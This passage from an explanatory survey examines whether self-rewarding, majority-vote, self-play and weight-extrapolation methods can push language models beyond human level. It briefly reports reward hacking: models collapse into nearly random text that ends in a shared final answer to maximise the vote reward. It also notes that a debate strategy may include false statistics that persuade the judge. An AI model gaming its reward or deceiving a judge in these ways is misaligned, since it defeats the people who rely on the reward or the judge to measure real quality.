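The vector v is an average of the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each of the starting model's possible correct answers more likely, weighted by how often the starting model gives that answer. A correct answer that the starting model almost never gives therefore has almost no influence on v. Because v depends only on the starting model, it stays the same throughout training. Only the factor multiplying it changes, rising slowly from 0.5 when 20% of the answers are correct to 2 when 80% are.

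This derivation assumes that the model stays close to its starting point, which is close to assuming the straight line it is meant to explain. The experimental test is more independent. Wang and colleagues made supervised fine-tuning noisier by reversing the training signal for randomly chosen tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added too much noise. Noise therefore straightens the path, but it closed only a third to a half of the gap between this supervised run and the RLVR runs. According to the paper's list of runs, the supervised run also used a different model from any of the RLVR runs and a learning rate a thousand times higher than most of them. Either difference could explain some of the remaining gap.

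If the weights move in a straight line during training, two points on that line should be enough to predict later ones. Wang and colleagues drew a line through a model's weights at the start of training and after 300 steps, then extended it to predict the weights at later steps. The predicted models kept improving on the AIME until about step 900, then got worse. Even a small error in the line's direction causes an error in the predicted weights that grows in proportion to the distance extrapolated.

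Returning to real training at intervals gave better results. An ordinary run took 1,100 steps to reach about 38% on the 2024 AIME. A run that alternated 20 real steps with 100 projected ones reached the same score with 180 real steps, about a sixth as many. The reduction was smaller near the top of the range of scores. To reach 40%, a run that alternated 100 real steps with 100 projected ones needed 900 real steps and was only 1.6 times as efficient as ordinary training.

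### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea furthest with a method called RELEX, which treats each weight tensor separately. A tensor is one of the tables of numbers that make up the network, such as the weights of a single layer.

RELEX first needs a short stretch of real training, typically 75 steps, with a saved copy of the model after every step. For each tensor, it subtracts the starting weights from every saved copy, which gives 75 records of how far the weights had moved. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then finds the one direction that accounts for as much of this movement as possible. RELEX ignores all movement in other directions, so a single number describes how far the tensor had moved by each step. It fits a straight line to those numbers and extends the line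 to a later step T:

predicted weights at step T = starting weights + (a × T + b) × direction

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the line.

In the two-weight example, suppose that 75 steps of training have moved the weights steadily from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.03, 1.985). If they kept moving in the same direction at the same pace, the change after 500 steps would be about 6.7 times as large, so RELEX would predict weights of (1.2, 1.9). It predicts every tensor this way and assembles the results into a complete model without further training.

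Wei and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen models. They trained each one for 500 steps with GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, until its accuracy stopped rising. They then compared the result with a RELEX prediction from the early part of the same run:

| Model | MATH before training | MATH after full RLVR | MATH with RELEX | Share of the training RELEX needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
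| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 20% |

The predicted models scored about as well as the fully trained ones. Averaged over MATH and five harder sets of contest problems, the two smaller predicted models scored slightly higher than their fully trained versions (30.0% against 28.4%, and 43.0% against 42.3%), while the largest scored slightly lower (46.2% against 47.1%).

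More complicated predictions were no better. When Wei and colleagues kept the five or ten main directions in each tensor instead of one, the smallest model's accuracy on MATH fell by about a point. They think the extra directions mostly contain random noise from training, which a long projection would amplify. Replacing the straight line with a cubic curve gave an accuracy of 0.1%.

Most of the improvement happened early, which makes the savings less surprising. When Wei and colleagues projected 75 steps of training only to step 100, the predicted models already had between 67% and 84% of the gain from the full run. RELEX therefore had to predict only the last part of the improvement. The full runs also continued until they had leveled off, which makes the savings from skipping the later steps look especially large.

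Projecting the weights past the end of the real training run gave almost no improvement. Wei and colleagues used 50 to 125 steps of real training to project the weights as far as step 1,000, twice the length of the real run. On MATH, no RELEX prediction beat the fully trained model by more than 0.2 points, and some were far worse. When the prediction used only 50 real steps, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 22.7% at step 1,000, less than a third of its accuracy before any training. Using more real steps fixed most of this problem for the 8-billion-parameter model but made it worse for the 4-billion-parameter one, so a developer would have to find the right number by trial and error.

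These runs are the most direct test of the hope that a skill is a direction in the weights and that a model can gain more of the skill by moving further along it. Accuracy had nearly stopped rising by the end of the real training. Moving the weights further in a straight line recovered the accuracy that training would have achieved and hardly anything beyond it.

### Moving the gain into another model

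A task vector can also carry the effect of reward training from one model to another. *Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) starts with two published versions of the same Qwen2.5 model. One had been through supervised fine-tuning on school arithmetic problems, and the other had also been through GRPO on the same problems. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's should remove most of what both had learned from the data and leave the contribution of the reward. The paper then adds this "reasoning vector" to Qwen's standard instruction-following model.

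Adding the vector raised the standard 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, from 45.1% to 47.7%. Accuracy reached 50.0% when the prompt also told the model to think step by step. Zbeeb and colleagues usually cite the larger 4.9-point gain, but they didn't report the unmodified model's accuracy with that prompt, so the 2.6-point gain is a better measure of the vector's own contribution. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points from the vector alone. Although the vectors came from arithmetic training, they also improved the models' scores on programming tasks by 2 to 3 points in most cases.

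Subtracting the vector from the smaller model cut its accuracy on arithmetic to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the vector contains a reasoning ability. But changing a model's weights can damage it in many ways, and the paper doesn't report the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same size, a control that Ilharco and colleagues used. All the results come from single runs.

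Raising the vector's scale above 1 didn't help here either. With the prompt included, accuracy was 47.2% at a scale of 0.5, 50.0% at 1 and 48.1% at 1.5. Transfer works only between models with the same architecture and, ideally, the same pretraining, so a developer can't take the vector from a leading company's model and add it to an unrelated one.

Researchers also use the name "task vector" for a vector in the space of a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes afresh for each input while its weights stay the same. To make one, a researcher might run a model on questions that require reasoning and on questions that require only memory, average the activations in one layer for each group, and subtract the memory average from the reasoning average. Adding the difference to the activations while the model answers a new question can push it toward reasoning without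 changing the weights. Researchers can use such a vector to study how a model represents a task, but not to learn what a training run changed, so it has little bearing on whether reward training adds ability.

### Can a straight path lead to new abilities?

Wang and colleagues think their results support the view that RLVR draws out existing abilities. The later training steps mostly reinforce a direction from the early ones, whereas one might expect the path of the weights to bend whenever the model discovered a new method. In their derivation, that direction depends only on correct answers the starting model could already give. They suggest that developers who want new skills should emphasize rare successes in training, for example by sampling more answers per problem or by saving unusual correct answers and training on them again.

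There is fairly good evidence that the task vector settles on its direction early in reward training. Ilharco and colleagues found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the vector soon pointed in nearly its final direction. Imitating examples can teach a model things it didn't know, so an early direction doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new.

Steady changes in the weights can also produce sudden changes in what a model can do. In the earlier example, a solution depends on 40 choices, and a model with an even chance at each finds it about once in a trillion attempts. Suppose training raises the logarithm of each probability at a steady rate until the model makes each choice correctly 98% of the time. Halfway through, the chance of each correct choice is 70%, and the model still solves the problem less than once in a million attempts. By the end, it solves it 45%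 of the time. Neither the path of the weights nor the probabilities of single tokens would show when the ability appeared. The model would have to learn these choices from easier problems, because at first it would almost never solve this one.

This example also fits Lee's word "rapidly". A skill that requires many correct steps can go from almost complete failure to frequent success late in a training run, even though the training process stays the same.

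The small models and short runs in these experiments limit what they can show. RELEX was tested only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on one set of mathematics problems until they stopped improving. Going beyond human level would require avoiding such a plateau, perhaps by giving the model harder problems as it improves, as in the repeated cycles of Cai and colleagues. Wang and colleagues expect that the path would then be a series of straight pieces, with a bend whenever the problems change. If they are right, one could predict from the early steps of a run where the current set of problems leads, but not what the model could learn from the next set.

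## Models that supply their own reward

Human judgment is a poor reward once a model's work is too good for people to assess reliably, and most skills have no automatic check like a proof checker. If the model judged its own answers instead, the reward would be limited by the model's ability to recognize its own mistakes rather than by human ability.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. In ordinary RLHF, human ability may limit the reward model, and the reward model can't improve alongside the policy because developers freeze it before they train the policy. The team, from Meta and New York University, therefore used one model as both the policy and the reward model.

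The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each grading example includes a written explanation and a score of up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A fine-tuned copy of Llama wrote these examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked answers in the same order as people had.

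A separate chat model then wrote new requests, and the fine-tuned Llama wrote four answers to each. The Llama graded each of its own answers three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. They paired the best answer with the worst, dropped ties, and trained the model on the pairs by preference optimization. The improved model then answered and graded the next batch. The first pass produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

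| | Human data only | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The final model had a higher win rate than Claude 2 and one early version of GPT-4, but its answers had become 2.3 times as long, which may have helped it with the judge. It improved little at mathematics and logic. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, and they expected the gains to level off in practice.

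The second row of the table measures agreement with people, so it can't show that the model became a better judge than they are. Suppose the human rankers put the better answer first 80% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with them on only 80% of pairs, which is less often than this model did. To detect superhuman judgment, researchers would need questions whose answers they could establish without relying on human rankings.

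Later versions changed how the model judges. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has the model assess its own judgments as well, so that training improves its judging directly. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a solution, because earlier methods had done poorly on mathematics.

### The gap between checking and generating

Self-rewarding can work only if a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers from a model f. A verifier g scores each answer, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The filtered model f′ gives each answer a probability proportional to

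f(y | x) × w( score_g(x, y) )

The generation-verification gap is the improvement that comes from filtering:

gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If training on the filtered answers reproduces their quality to within ε, the next model improves by at least gap − ε.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and as a verifier it accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 64% of the answers it accepts are right, so the gap is 24 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest possible improvement on that question. If the model had these same rates on every question, the relative gap would be 24/60, or 40%.

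These definitions don't refer to people, so they set no ceiling at human level. But they limit the model to correcting mistakes it can detect. If the verifier always accepts the same answers, after one round of training the model writes only answers that the verifier accepts. The gap is then zero, and further rounds leave accuracy at 64%.

Real models behaved much like this. Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school arithmetic with four Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for large models as for small ones. The models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts but fewer when allowed many, perhaps because they rejected rare correct answers that they couldn't verify.

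The gap depended heavily on the task. In mathematics, the smallest models couldn't improve themselves at all, but with some checking methods the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. On trivia questions, a 72-billion-parameter model was right 41% of the time, and filtering added less than a percentage point, since recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised that model's success rate from 9% to 26%. The smaller versions gained almost nothing, even though checking a finished sudoku requires only a few simple rules.

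Song and colleagues used different models to write and to check, and found that the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank as the writer improved, because better writers make subtler mistakes. So as a model that checks its own work gets better at writing, it must also get better at checking to keep the same gap.

A model's judgments of its own work don't have to be very accurate to help it improve. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked small models to write a sentence using a given set of words, then to say whether the sentence had used them all correctly. A model with 780 million parameters wrote acceptable sentences 27% of the time and judged them correctly 42% of the time. They take this as evidence that judging is easier than writing. But the two percentages aren't comparable,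 since a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 73% of the time.

Even such a poor judge can supply a useful reward if it accepts good answers more often than bad ones. If it accepted 90% of the good sentences and 75% of the bad ones, it would be right only 43% of the time, but keeping only the sentences it accepted would raise the share of good ones from 27% to 31%. Pang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to maximize its own evaluations of its answers, and its accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%.

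### Sharpening

When a model supplies its own reward, no outside information enters the loop, so it isn't obvious why the model improves. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, note that self-training can't create information the model lacks, which follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. They attribute the improvement to what they call sharpening. A model may rate a good answer highly but seldom produce it, and self-training makes the answers it already rates highest more likely.

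The simplest rating is the probability that the original model, π_base, gives to a whole answer:

r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

Let y*(x) be the most probable complete answer to prompt x. A new model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P_x[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

where P_x is the probability over randomly drawn prompts. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the new model must give the original model's favorite answer at least 90% of the time, on at least 95% of prompts.

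With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Karan and Du's power sampling approximates this distribution without training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes repeated rounds of the process, with the model's latest probabilities as the reward each time. If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If one answer starts at 60% and the only other at 40%, the first rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it is correct.

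A sharpened model can therefore be no better than the answers the original model ranks highest. If the original model learned by imitation, choosing its highest-ranked answer is similar to the majority vote that made the chess models better than the players they imitated. Like that vote, it doesn't correct mistakes that most of the imitated people share.

Reaching even this ceiling can take a great deal of sampling. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

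1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)

They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. The result applies to any method that only draws answers from the original model and looks up their probabilities. If the favorite answer has a probability of one in 1,000 on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. A long answer can be the most probable one and still have a probability far below one in 1,000. Methods that explore other answers can sometimes succeed with fewer samples, but they are still looking for the same favorite answer.

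Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model's most probable answers tend to be correct. For seven models and six sets of questions, they drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. In 24 of the 42 combinations, this was more accurate than ordinary decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Mistral-7B's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 26% relative to its starting level, while GPT-3.5's accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 12%. A model's confidence therefore seems to be a weak guide to whether its answer is correct, and its reliability varies with the model and the subject.

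### Agreement as the reward

The reward can also come from comparing a model's answers to the same question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it.

At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. The researchers trained the model on three collections of problems and tested it on contests outside them. With two of the collections, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained on the true answers. With each of the three, it was roughly twice as accurate as the original model.

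On DAPO, the third and hardest collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving it slowly. The reward jumped to its maximum as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree with each other. The same collapse occurred on one of the easier collections after longer training.

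Majority voting can teach a model wrong answers well before a collapse. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. In a typical group of 15 solutions, 6 are right and 9 are wrong, so the wrong ones get a reward of 1 and the right ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. GRPO gives each wrong solution an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22, so training makes the right answer less likely.

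By chance, the right answer wins the vote in about 21% of such groups, and training then makes it more likely. But the wrong answer wins more often, so the right answer's probability falls overall. Once it has dropped to 30%, the right answer wins in only 5% of groups, and the model ends up giving the wrong answer every time.

Average accuracy can still rise while this happens. Suppose the model starts with a 60% chance of success on seven problems out of ten and a 40% chance on the other three, for an average accuracy of 54%. If training makes every majority answer unanimous, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now always gets the last three wrong. The early gains are real, but on these problems they can't exceed what a majority vote would have achieved without training. To do better, the model would have to learn something on one problem that changes the majority answer on another.

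Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the collapse. Stopping training at the right moment worked, but they used a small set of true answers to find that moment. Taking the votes from the original model and never updating them kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, which suggests that updating the votes as the model changes may add little except instability. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse and came close to the result of training on the whole collection with true answers. The researchers could select the easiest problems by how lopsided the votes were.

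### Models that reward each other

Voting fails when a model repeats the same mistake across its answers, so a different model might make a better judge. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained two models at once and rewarded each for matching the other's majority answer. The models shared no weights and came from different families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. One of them also saw a version of each problem that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded, to make their mistakes less alike.

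The paper analyzes a simplified case in which all wrong answers count as one. Let p be a model's initial chance of giving the right answer. A model that rewards itself ends up always right if p is above 1/2 and always wrong if p is below 1/2. Two models that reward each other, with chances p_A and p_B, both end up right if

p_A + p_B > 1

and both wrong if the sum is less than 1. Suppose one model has a 90% chance on half of the problems and 20% on the rest, while its partner has the opposite strengths. Alone, each would learn the right answer to half of the problems. Together they would learn them all, since the sum is always 1.1.

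A partner can also make a model worse. If the two models have 60% and 30% chances of answering correctly, the first would have settled on the right answer by itself, but its partner shifts it to the wrong one. Co-RL therefore depends on pairs in which one model tends to be confidently right where the other is wrong.

The researchers trained on competition mathematics and tested the models on seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. For comparison, they trained each model on its own majority vote with a similar method called TTRL, and on the true answers. These are the average scores:

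| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Partner's majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL raised scores by 3.0 to 7.9 points. It did slightly better than training with true answers on all four models, though chance could explain the small margins. It also avoided TTRL's collapse in longer runs. Pairs whose answers agreed less at the end of training had gained more over TTRL, which supports the idea that a partner is useful because it makes different mistakes.

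However, the training still uses information from outside the loop. Each model draws on its own pretraining, and DeepSeek-R1 supplies the rewording. People also wrote the problems and chose ones with a single definite answer, which vote counting requires. The data-processing argument now applies to the whole group of models, so the limit is higher but still exists.

A developer with the strongest model would have only weaker partners to choose from. Co-RL offers some evidence that a weaker partner can still help. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when trained alongside a Qwen model less than half its size, compared with 54.9% when trained on its own vote. It reached only 55.8% when the smaller model taught it without learning in return. But Yang, Bian and colleagues compare Co-RL with other training methods, not with people, and all of these models are far weaker than frontier models.

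### Self-supervision on open-ended tasks

A research report has no final answer to vote on. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to build a reward for tasks like this from a single model, Qwen3.6-27B. Their method, MASS, has copies of the model work as a team. A written plan gives each copy a role, instructions and a description of what to report to the copy in charge.

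Each cycle has two stages. In the first, the team carries out a task, and the model compares the result with the best one so far, explains which is better, and uses this feedback to revise the plan. In the second, the team carries out the best plan for each task 18 times. The model ranks the results by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers fine-tune it on the records of the top 15. They remove the plan from these records so that the model learns to organize the work without being told how.

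The researchers ran two cycles on eight research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the trained model's work with the original's on three new tasks. They preferred the trained model's work in 53.9% of judgments after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The lead after one cycle came from a single task, and the trained model narrowly lost on the other two.

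The model's agreement with the two outside models' judgments also rose, from 73% to 91% and then 93%. This measure has the same weakness as Yuan and colleagues', except that it compares the model with stronger models instead of people. The researchers found that poor judging wasn't the main thing slowing the search for better plans. Using GPT-5.5 only as the judge helped less than using it both to judge and to revise the plans.

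Results on public benchmarks were less impressive. On MLR-Bench, where models carry out machine-learning research and write it up, the average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 after training. But a missing paper scores zero, and the number of papers the model finished rose from 31 to 50 out of 60. The average score of finished papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88, so the whole gain came from finishing more of them. A second research benchmark showed the same pattern, and scores on two coding benchmarks fell slightly.

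This loop also used outside information. GPT-5.5 had written the tasks, and the model could run its code to see whether it worked, a check that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. The two outside judges measured the results but had no influence on training.

One benchmark, DSBench, has 74 tasks that involve making predictions from data, scored so that 0 matches a simple baseline and 1 matches the best human result. The model scored 0.473 before training and 0.482 after two cycles, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. Lee, Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the model had become a better judge of research than people are.

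## Self-play, from board games to language models

A model that grades its own answers can't correct the mistakes it fails to notice. In a board game, the rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade the play. A program can play millions of games against copies of itself and learn from the results, and in several games, programs trained this way have played well above the level of the best people. Lee suggested self-play as a source of reward for language models too, but most uses of language have no rule that determines a winner.

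### Games that programs mastered by playing themselves

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself at IBM in the early 1990s. It played almost as well as the best humans, and later programs surpassed them. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had studied human games before playing against itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A year later AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and won all 100 of its games against the version that had beaten Lee. Its successor AlphaZero then outplayed the strongest chess program of the time.

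Some of the winning strategies were new. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the poker program Libratus outplayed champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" that weren't part of top-level play at the time. A program that only reproduced human poker more reliably would have been unlikely to make them.

Programs took longer to play the board game Stratego well, because players can't identify their opponent's pieces. They typically learn what a piece is only when it meets another piece in battle (DeepMind, 2022). DeepMind's program DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games against itself, according to The Decoder. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash finished third in that year's ranking with a rating of 1799, behind two people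 rated 1868 and 1831.

In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe a Stratego program that surpassed the best human players at a cost of a few thousand dollars. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records a series between the program and Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The program won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It scored 85% of the points, which equals a lead of about 300 rating points under the Elo formula. Niemeijer knew that the program would play one fixed strategy throughout, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them in later games. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that the system also beat top players at other strategy games.

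The method has also become simpler. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play an online war game with hidden information. They used no human games and no reward except winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a public ladder over two months.

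### Why an equilibrium doesn't lose

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose the players take each side equally often, so that neither has an advantage, and let v(a, b) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy a against strategy b. Swapping the players reverses the payoff:

v(a, b) = −v(b, a)

A strategy s is an equilibrium strategy if no strategy b beats it on average, so v(b, s) ≤ 0 for every b. By the first equation, v(s, b) ≥ 0 for every b. A player who uses s therefore at least breaks even in the long run, even against an opponent who knows the strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a strategy if the players may choose moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability 1/3.

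A strategy that guarantees at least breaking even may not beat a weak opponent. The random rock-paper-scissors player only breaks even, on average, against someone who always plays rock. In chess or Stratego, though, people make mistakes that lose them material or position, and a program close to equilibrium will profit from many of them.

Self-play doesn't automatically find the equilibrium. A program that only learns to beat its latest version could cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Researchers prevent such cycles by averaging over past strategies or penalizing large changes. Straka and colleagues found that a running average of their program's weights consistently played better than the latest weights, perhaps for a related reason. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) note in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that self-play provably reaches optimal play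 in some zero-sum games, given enough computing power and a large enough model.

The other advantage of self-play is a well-matched opponent. A beginner who loses every game to a champion always gets the same reward, so it can't tell good moves from bad ones. A program playing its own copy wins about half of the games that aren't drawn, whatever its level of skill, so it can keep learning from the results which play is better.

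Language tasks usually lack an exact score and are seldom zero-sum. When two people plan a trip or fix a program together, both gain from doing it well. In cooperative tasks like these, self-play can settle on a habit that works only between copies of the same program. For example, two copies of a driving program that learn to keep left will never crash into each other, but they will crash in a country where people keep right. According to Liao and colleagues, programs that learned to communicate through self-play have invented codes that people can't interpret.

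Turning a task into a contest doesn't necessarily help. Two copies of a model can debate a business plan in front of a judge, and the debate is zero-sum if exactly one side wins. But an equilibrium strategy is one that no other strategy can beat at persuading that judge. If false statistics persuade the judge, the strategy may well include them.

### SPIN: playing against an earlier self

One early method kept the opponent but took its truth from human text. SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), starts with a supervised fine-tuned model and the human answers it learned from. In each round, the current model writes its own answer y′ to every prompt x. Training then teaches the next model to favor the human answer y over y′, by reducing

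loss = −log sigmoid( λ × [ log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) − log( π(y′ | x) / π_old(y′ | x) ) ] )

where λ is a positive constant. The bracket is positive if the new model has raised the probability of the human answer by a larger factor than that of the old model's answer. The new model then becomes the opponent for the next round.

The self-play method SPIN helps for as long as the model's answers differ from people's. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 without new human data.

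Once the old model writes exactly as people do, the new model can learn nothing more from the game. The human answer and the old model's answer then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to occur with the two answers swapped. Suppose λ is 1 and the new model favors one answer of a pair so that the bracket equals 1. Its loss is 0.31 when that answer is the human one and 1.31 when it isn't, for an average of 0.81. With no preference, its loss is always 0.69, so the new model does best by staying the same as the old one.

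SPIN thus trains a model to match the distribution of human answers, and the paper acknowledges that this limits how well the model can perform. A model that matched the distribution could still outperform individual writers, as the chess imitators outperformed individual players, but SPIN cannot reward an answer for being better than the human one.

### Games played in words

Other researchers kept the exact score and looked for games played in language. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), known as SPAG, used a game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it without realizing. The defender tries to work out the word and may guess it once. A program can decide the result from the text, and one player's win is the other's loss. The models first imitated games played by GPT-4, then learned from games between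 copies of themselves. Their scores on reasoning benchmarks rose.

*SPIRAL* (2025) used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by more than 8 points, although the game contains no mathematics problems.

The zero-sum guarantee covers only the game itself. Harold Kuhn worked out perfect play for his poker in 1950, so a model that played it perfectly would add nothing to what people know. Researchers are interested in the transfer to mathematics, which has no such guarantee. Some of that transfer may also come from a simple habit. Beginning responses with "Alright" was enough to improve a Qwen base model's AIME results, and practicing careful reasoning in any game might teach a similar habit.

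### Negotiating with copies and with people

Liao and colleagues tested whether self-play also works in games that aren't zero-sum, and had people play the trained models. In their game, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can earn at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, then each submits a proposal. If the proposals don't match, both get nothing.

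A single number turns this into three games. If X is a player's own points and Y is the other player's, the reward is

R = X + λY

With λ = 0 the players care only about their own points, with λ = 1 they share a common goal, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

In each round, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games. The researchers kept the games with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They paid 60 crowdworkers to play against the models, with a bonus for each point earned. In the table, the scores after training come from the best round, and the agreement rates come from the tenth.

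| Game and partner | Score before | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Own points, with a person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Common goal, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Common goal, with a person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

With human partners, the models scored 6 times as much as before in the first game and 2.5 times as much in the second. So self-play didn't produce a private code here, at least within ten rounds. However, the models started out very weak. They invented items, broke the rules and rarely reached a deal. Liao and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often, and they saw no sign that the models had learned negotiating tactics.

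Imitating people worked almost as well as self-play. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 games between people, it scored 4.8 with human partners in the first game, compared with 4.9 after self-play. Adding two rounds of self-play to the fine-tuned model raised the score to 5.7. These results measure improvement over the untrained model and can't show that any model negotiates better than people do.

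Self-play failed in the zero-sum version, where the theory applies. The models made more deals with their own copies but did no better against GPT-4. The theory's guarantee doesn't help here because a player can always get zero by refusing every deal, and since the opponent can do the same, no strategy can guarantee more. Refusing to trade is therefore already an equilibrium, and a model can learn to do that without learning anything about negotiation.

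Lee's condition that a model must start near human level also appears in a weak form. Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, made too few successful deals in the first round for training to begin.

### Models that set their own problems

A copy of the model can act as a teacher instead of an opponent. The copy, called the setter, writes problems, and the model, called the solver, tries to answer them. A program checks the answers if the subject allows it.

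*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this for programming with a single model in both roles. The setter writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The interpreter determines which answers are correct, so the model's mistakes about what a program does can't end up in the answer key.

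The setter earns more for harder problems, as long as the solver can sometimes solve them. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the setter's reward is

0 if p = 0, and otherwise 1 − p

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for a different task. The setter's reward is 0.75 if the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, and highest, at 0.875, if it succeeds in only one. The setter gets nothing if the solver succeeds in all 8, because the problem was too easy, or in none, because the problem may be impossible. The rewarded problems overlap with the ones GRPO can learn from.

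Absolute Zero used no human-written problems, yet its 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher on average on mathematics and coding benchmarks than the best comparable models trained on tens of thousands of such problems. The starting model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human code and mathematics.

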